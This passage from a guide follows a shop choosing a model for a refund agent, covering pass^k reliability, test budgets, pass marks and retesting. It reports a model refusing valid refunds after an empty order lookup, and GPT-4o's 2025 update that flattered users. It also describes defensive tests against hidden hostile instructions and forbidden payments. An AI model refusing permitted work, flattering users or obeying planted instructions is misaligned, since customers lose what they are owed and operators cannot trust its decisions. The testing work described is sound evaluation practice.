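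Multiplying the average success rate by itself doesn't give the right answer when some cases are harder than others. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 51.7% in Li and colleagues' tests. Raised to the power of 20, that would be about 0.0002%, yet the model succeeded on all 20 attempts for 10.9% of the tasks:

| Model | Success on one try | Success on all 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
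| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Kimi K3 is nine points behind Claude Opus 5 on one try and 30 points behind on all 20.

The combinations formula for pass^k needs enough runs to give a reliable estimate. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, and the formula gives a pass^8 of 2.2%. If the agent's true success rate were 80% and its runs were independent, pass^8 would be 17%. Ten runs of one task are too few to estimate the chance of eight successes in a row, so the shop uses k = 4 and averages over all its cases.

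#### Failures that never appeared

If a failure has probability q in each run, the chance of not seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. With n = 300, that chance is 5% when q is about 1%. So after 300 runs without a leaked address, the shop can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. At 20,000 refund requests a year, a 1% rate would still mean 200 leaks. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 runs without a leak.

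The 300 runs must also use different hidden instructions, because repeating one 300 times shows only that the agent resists that instruction. Tests can reveal a model that often attempts forbidden payments, but only code in the harness can make those payments rare enough.

### Spending less on the tests

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $0.44 per task on τ-bench's airline tasks. At that price, running three models five times each on 100 cases costs about $660. The median for long software tasks is $3.26 per task, so several studies from 2026 look for ways to run fewer of them.

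Ndzomga's method is to run a new agent only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. If a share p of agents pass a task, the information it gives about their ability is proportional to:

p(1 − p)

This is largest at a 50% pass rate and zero for a task that every agent passes or every agent fails. After the filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, the remaining ones still ranked agents well. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less accurate when the harness was new, so the method is better for choosing between models than for checking whether a model meets a pass mark.

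The shop has no earlier agents to learn from, so it needs a method that works without past results. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) covers several, including one that sorts tasks into categories and takes some from each. For an agent built on GPT-5.2 Codex, 100 of 500 software tasks chosen this way gave a success rate within 0.8 points of the full result and cut the cost from $225 to $47. Of the tasks a language model rated hardest, 53% exposed a failure, compared with 27% of randomly chosen tasks. The hard tasks are better for finding faults quickly, but the agent's success rate on them will be too low to serve as an estimate of its overall rate.

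Srinivasan and Menzies instead save money by testing fewer agents in full. They use successive halving, which gives every agent a small budget, drops the worse half, and gives the rest more. On software repair, this usually found an affordable agent that was statistically tied with the best one, for 6.6% of the cost of testing everything. The saving was smaller when the cost of a task wasn't known in advance, which is usually the case. The shop applies the same idea when it narrows six models to three and then to two.

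None of these shortcuts works when testing for failures the shop can't accept. A filter for medium difficulty removes cases that nearly every agent passes, which would include a test for a rare leak of a customer's address. The shop runs all its tests for those failures on both finalists.

### Three models in a simple harness

The simple harness has only the policy, the tools and the loop, and it is the same for every model. Each of the three remaining models handles the 100 cases five times. Another 40 cases include an order number that the customer has mistyped, so the lookup finds nothing:

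| Illustrative result | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on one try | 84% | 82% | 79% |
| Correct on four tries (pass^4) | 61% | 70% | 66% |
| Refused a valid refund after an empty lookup, of 40 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| Cost per run | $0.30 | $0.12 | $0.05 |

The success rates are too close to separate the models, but Model C's refusals rule it out. When a lookup returns nothing, a model should ask the customer to check the number. A harness that checks payments wouldn't detect these refusals, because no refund is attempted. The earlier questions couldn't have revealed them either, because they involved no real lookups.

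Model A scores higher on one try, and Model B scores much higher on four. The shop keeps both models, partly because models with similar scores can switch ranks in another harness.

### Two finalists in the real harness

The intended harness looks up the price paid, locks the refund tool until the customer agrees, and passes some cases to staff. The shop writes 300 new cases because it adjusted its instructions while working with the first 100, so scores on those would now be too high. Each model handles every new case four times, so the share of cases it gets right all four times directly estimates pass^4.

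Each model also gets 300 different hostile or forbidden requests, 100 reworded cases, 100 cases translated into Swahili and 50 that a person must handle. This brings the total for the two models to 3,500 runs, or about $1,540 at $0.44 per run.

The shop sets its pass marks above the rates it needs, to allow for the margin of error. It wants the agent to get at least 75% of cases right four times in a row. With 300 cases the margin is about 5 points, so it requires a measured 80%. A model whose true rate is 77% may fail this test, but the shop would rather reject an adequate model than deploy one whose true rate is below 75%.

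### The cost of a failure

The price of a run is only part of what an agent costs. If each failure costs the same amount, then:

cost per task = cost of a run + (1 − success rate) × cost of a failure

Suppose a failure costs $2. An agent that costs $0.40 per run and succeeds 80% of the time costs $0.40 + 0.2 × $2, or $0.80 per task. One that costs $0.10 per run and succeeds 60% of the time costs $0.10 + 0.4 × $2, or $0.90 per task, so it is more expensive overall despite its cheaper runs. The two agents cost the same when a failure costs $1.50, so the choice depends on the cost of a failure, which can't be read from a leaderboard.

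The builder should also measure the cost of a run directly. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the cost of one published run from its token records and got $41.76, while the leaderboard showed $489.29. The difference came from how the leaderboard counted text that the provider had stored and charged for at a lower rate.

For the refund agent, the shop separates needless calls for a person ($3) from wrong decisions ($24). Model A makes 4% needless calls and 6% wrong decisions, and model B makes 9% and 3%:

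- Model A: $0.30 + 0.04 × $3 + 0.06 × $24 = $1.86
- Model B: $0.12 + 0.09 × $3 + 0.03 × $24 = $1.11

Model B correctly settles slightly fewer cases than model A without help, but it is still the cheaper choice because it more often hands a case to a person where model A makes a mistake.

### The decision

The shop compares the results with the pass marks:

| Requirement | Pass mark | Model A | Model B |
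|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on one try | At least 85% | 90% | 88% |
| Correct on all four tries | At least 80% | 74% | 82% |
| Correct after rewording | At least 80% | 82% | 85% |
| Extra errors in Swahili, per 100 cases | At most 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Passed to a person when needed, of 50 | At least 45 | 38 | 47 |
| Forbidden actions completed, of 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forbidden actions attempted and blocked, of 300 | At most 3 | 9 | 1 |
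| Cost per case, with failures | At most $1.50 | $1.86 | $1.11 |
| Replies within 15 seconds | At least 95% | 97% | 98% |

Model B meets every requirement, while model A misses four despite its higher success rate on one try. A leaderboard that showed only that rate would rank A above B.

If both models had failed, the shop would have had to improve the harness, give the agent a smaller job or build nothing, rather than lower the pass marks to fit the results. If it had changed the harness, it would have needed fresh cases for the next test, for the same reason as before.

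The shop starts Model B on English-language refunds under $50 and reviews its decisions daily. The test covered only 300 ordinary cases, and the first weeks of real work will include situations that nobody at the shop thought of.

### How official guidance compares

Governments have published advice on most of these steps, but no single document covers them all. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is the closest to the shop's needs. It recommends testing whether an agent completes its task, follows policy, calls tools correctly and copes with errors. It also recommends testing the whole workflow repeatedly in realistic conditions, but warns against giving an agent early access to tools that affect the real world. Its section on testing doesn't specify how many runs to do or what score counts as a pass. IMDA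 added case studies to the framework in a May 2026 update, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the agency's draft guide AI 800-2, which covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. A companion document, AI 800-3, describes statistical models for the uncertainty in benchmark scores.

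Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft gives reliability too little weight. It objects that the draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and that it doesn't ask evaluators to record an agent's confidence. The comment recommends making repeated runs a basic requirement. In the shop's case, model A looked slightly better than model B on one try, and only the repeated runs showed that model A was less consistent.

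ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method that NIST published in August 2026 for organisations that want to build their own evaluations, including evaluations of agents. This is closer to what a builder needs than NIST's earlier work. Until the method is final, a builder can take the list of things to test from IMDA, the reporting rules from NIST and the measures from Princeton.

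### When to test again

The results apply only to the tested versions of model B and the harness. The shop should repeat the full test before it adopts a new model, and at least the relevant parts when it changes the instructions, a tool or the refund policy. A model that is better overall can still do worse in this agent, as GPT-6.2 Astra did at low reasoning effort.

A model can change without any decision by the builder. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the results of its standard tests and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. A refund agent built on such a model might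 have suddenly started to accept false claims about the 30-day limit.

Requesting a fixed, dated version of the model reduces this risk, though providers sometimes change what they serve under the same name. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* therefore recommends repeating tests at regular intervals to catch otherwise unnoticed declines. Every week, the shop reruns 100 cases that model B got right on all four tries, including several in which customers insist on a false policy. In the first weeks, about two fail each time. If nine fail one week, chance is a very unlikely explanation, so the shop stops automatic payments until it finds the cause.

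A model can also become unavailable for reasons that no test of it could have predicted. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers got them back only on 1 July, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

The shop therefore needs a fallback that it has already tested. Model A missed too many pass marks to replace model B directly, but it could draft replies and propose refunds for staff to approve. The shop runs that arrangement for a day every few months to check that the instructions still work with model A and to keep staff in practice.
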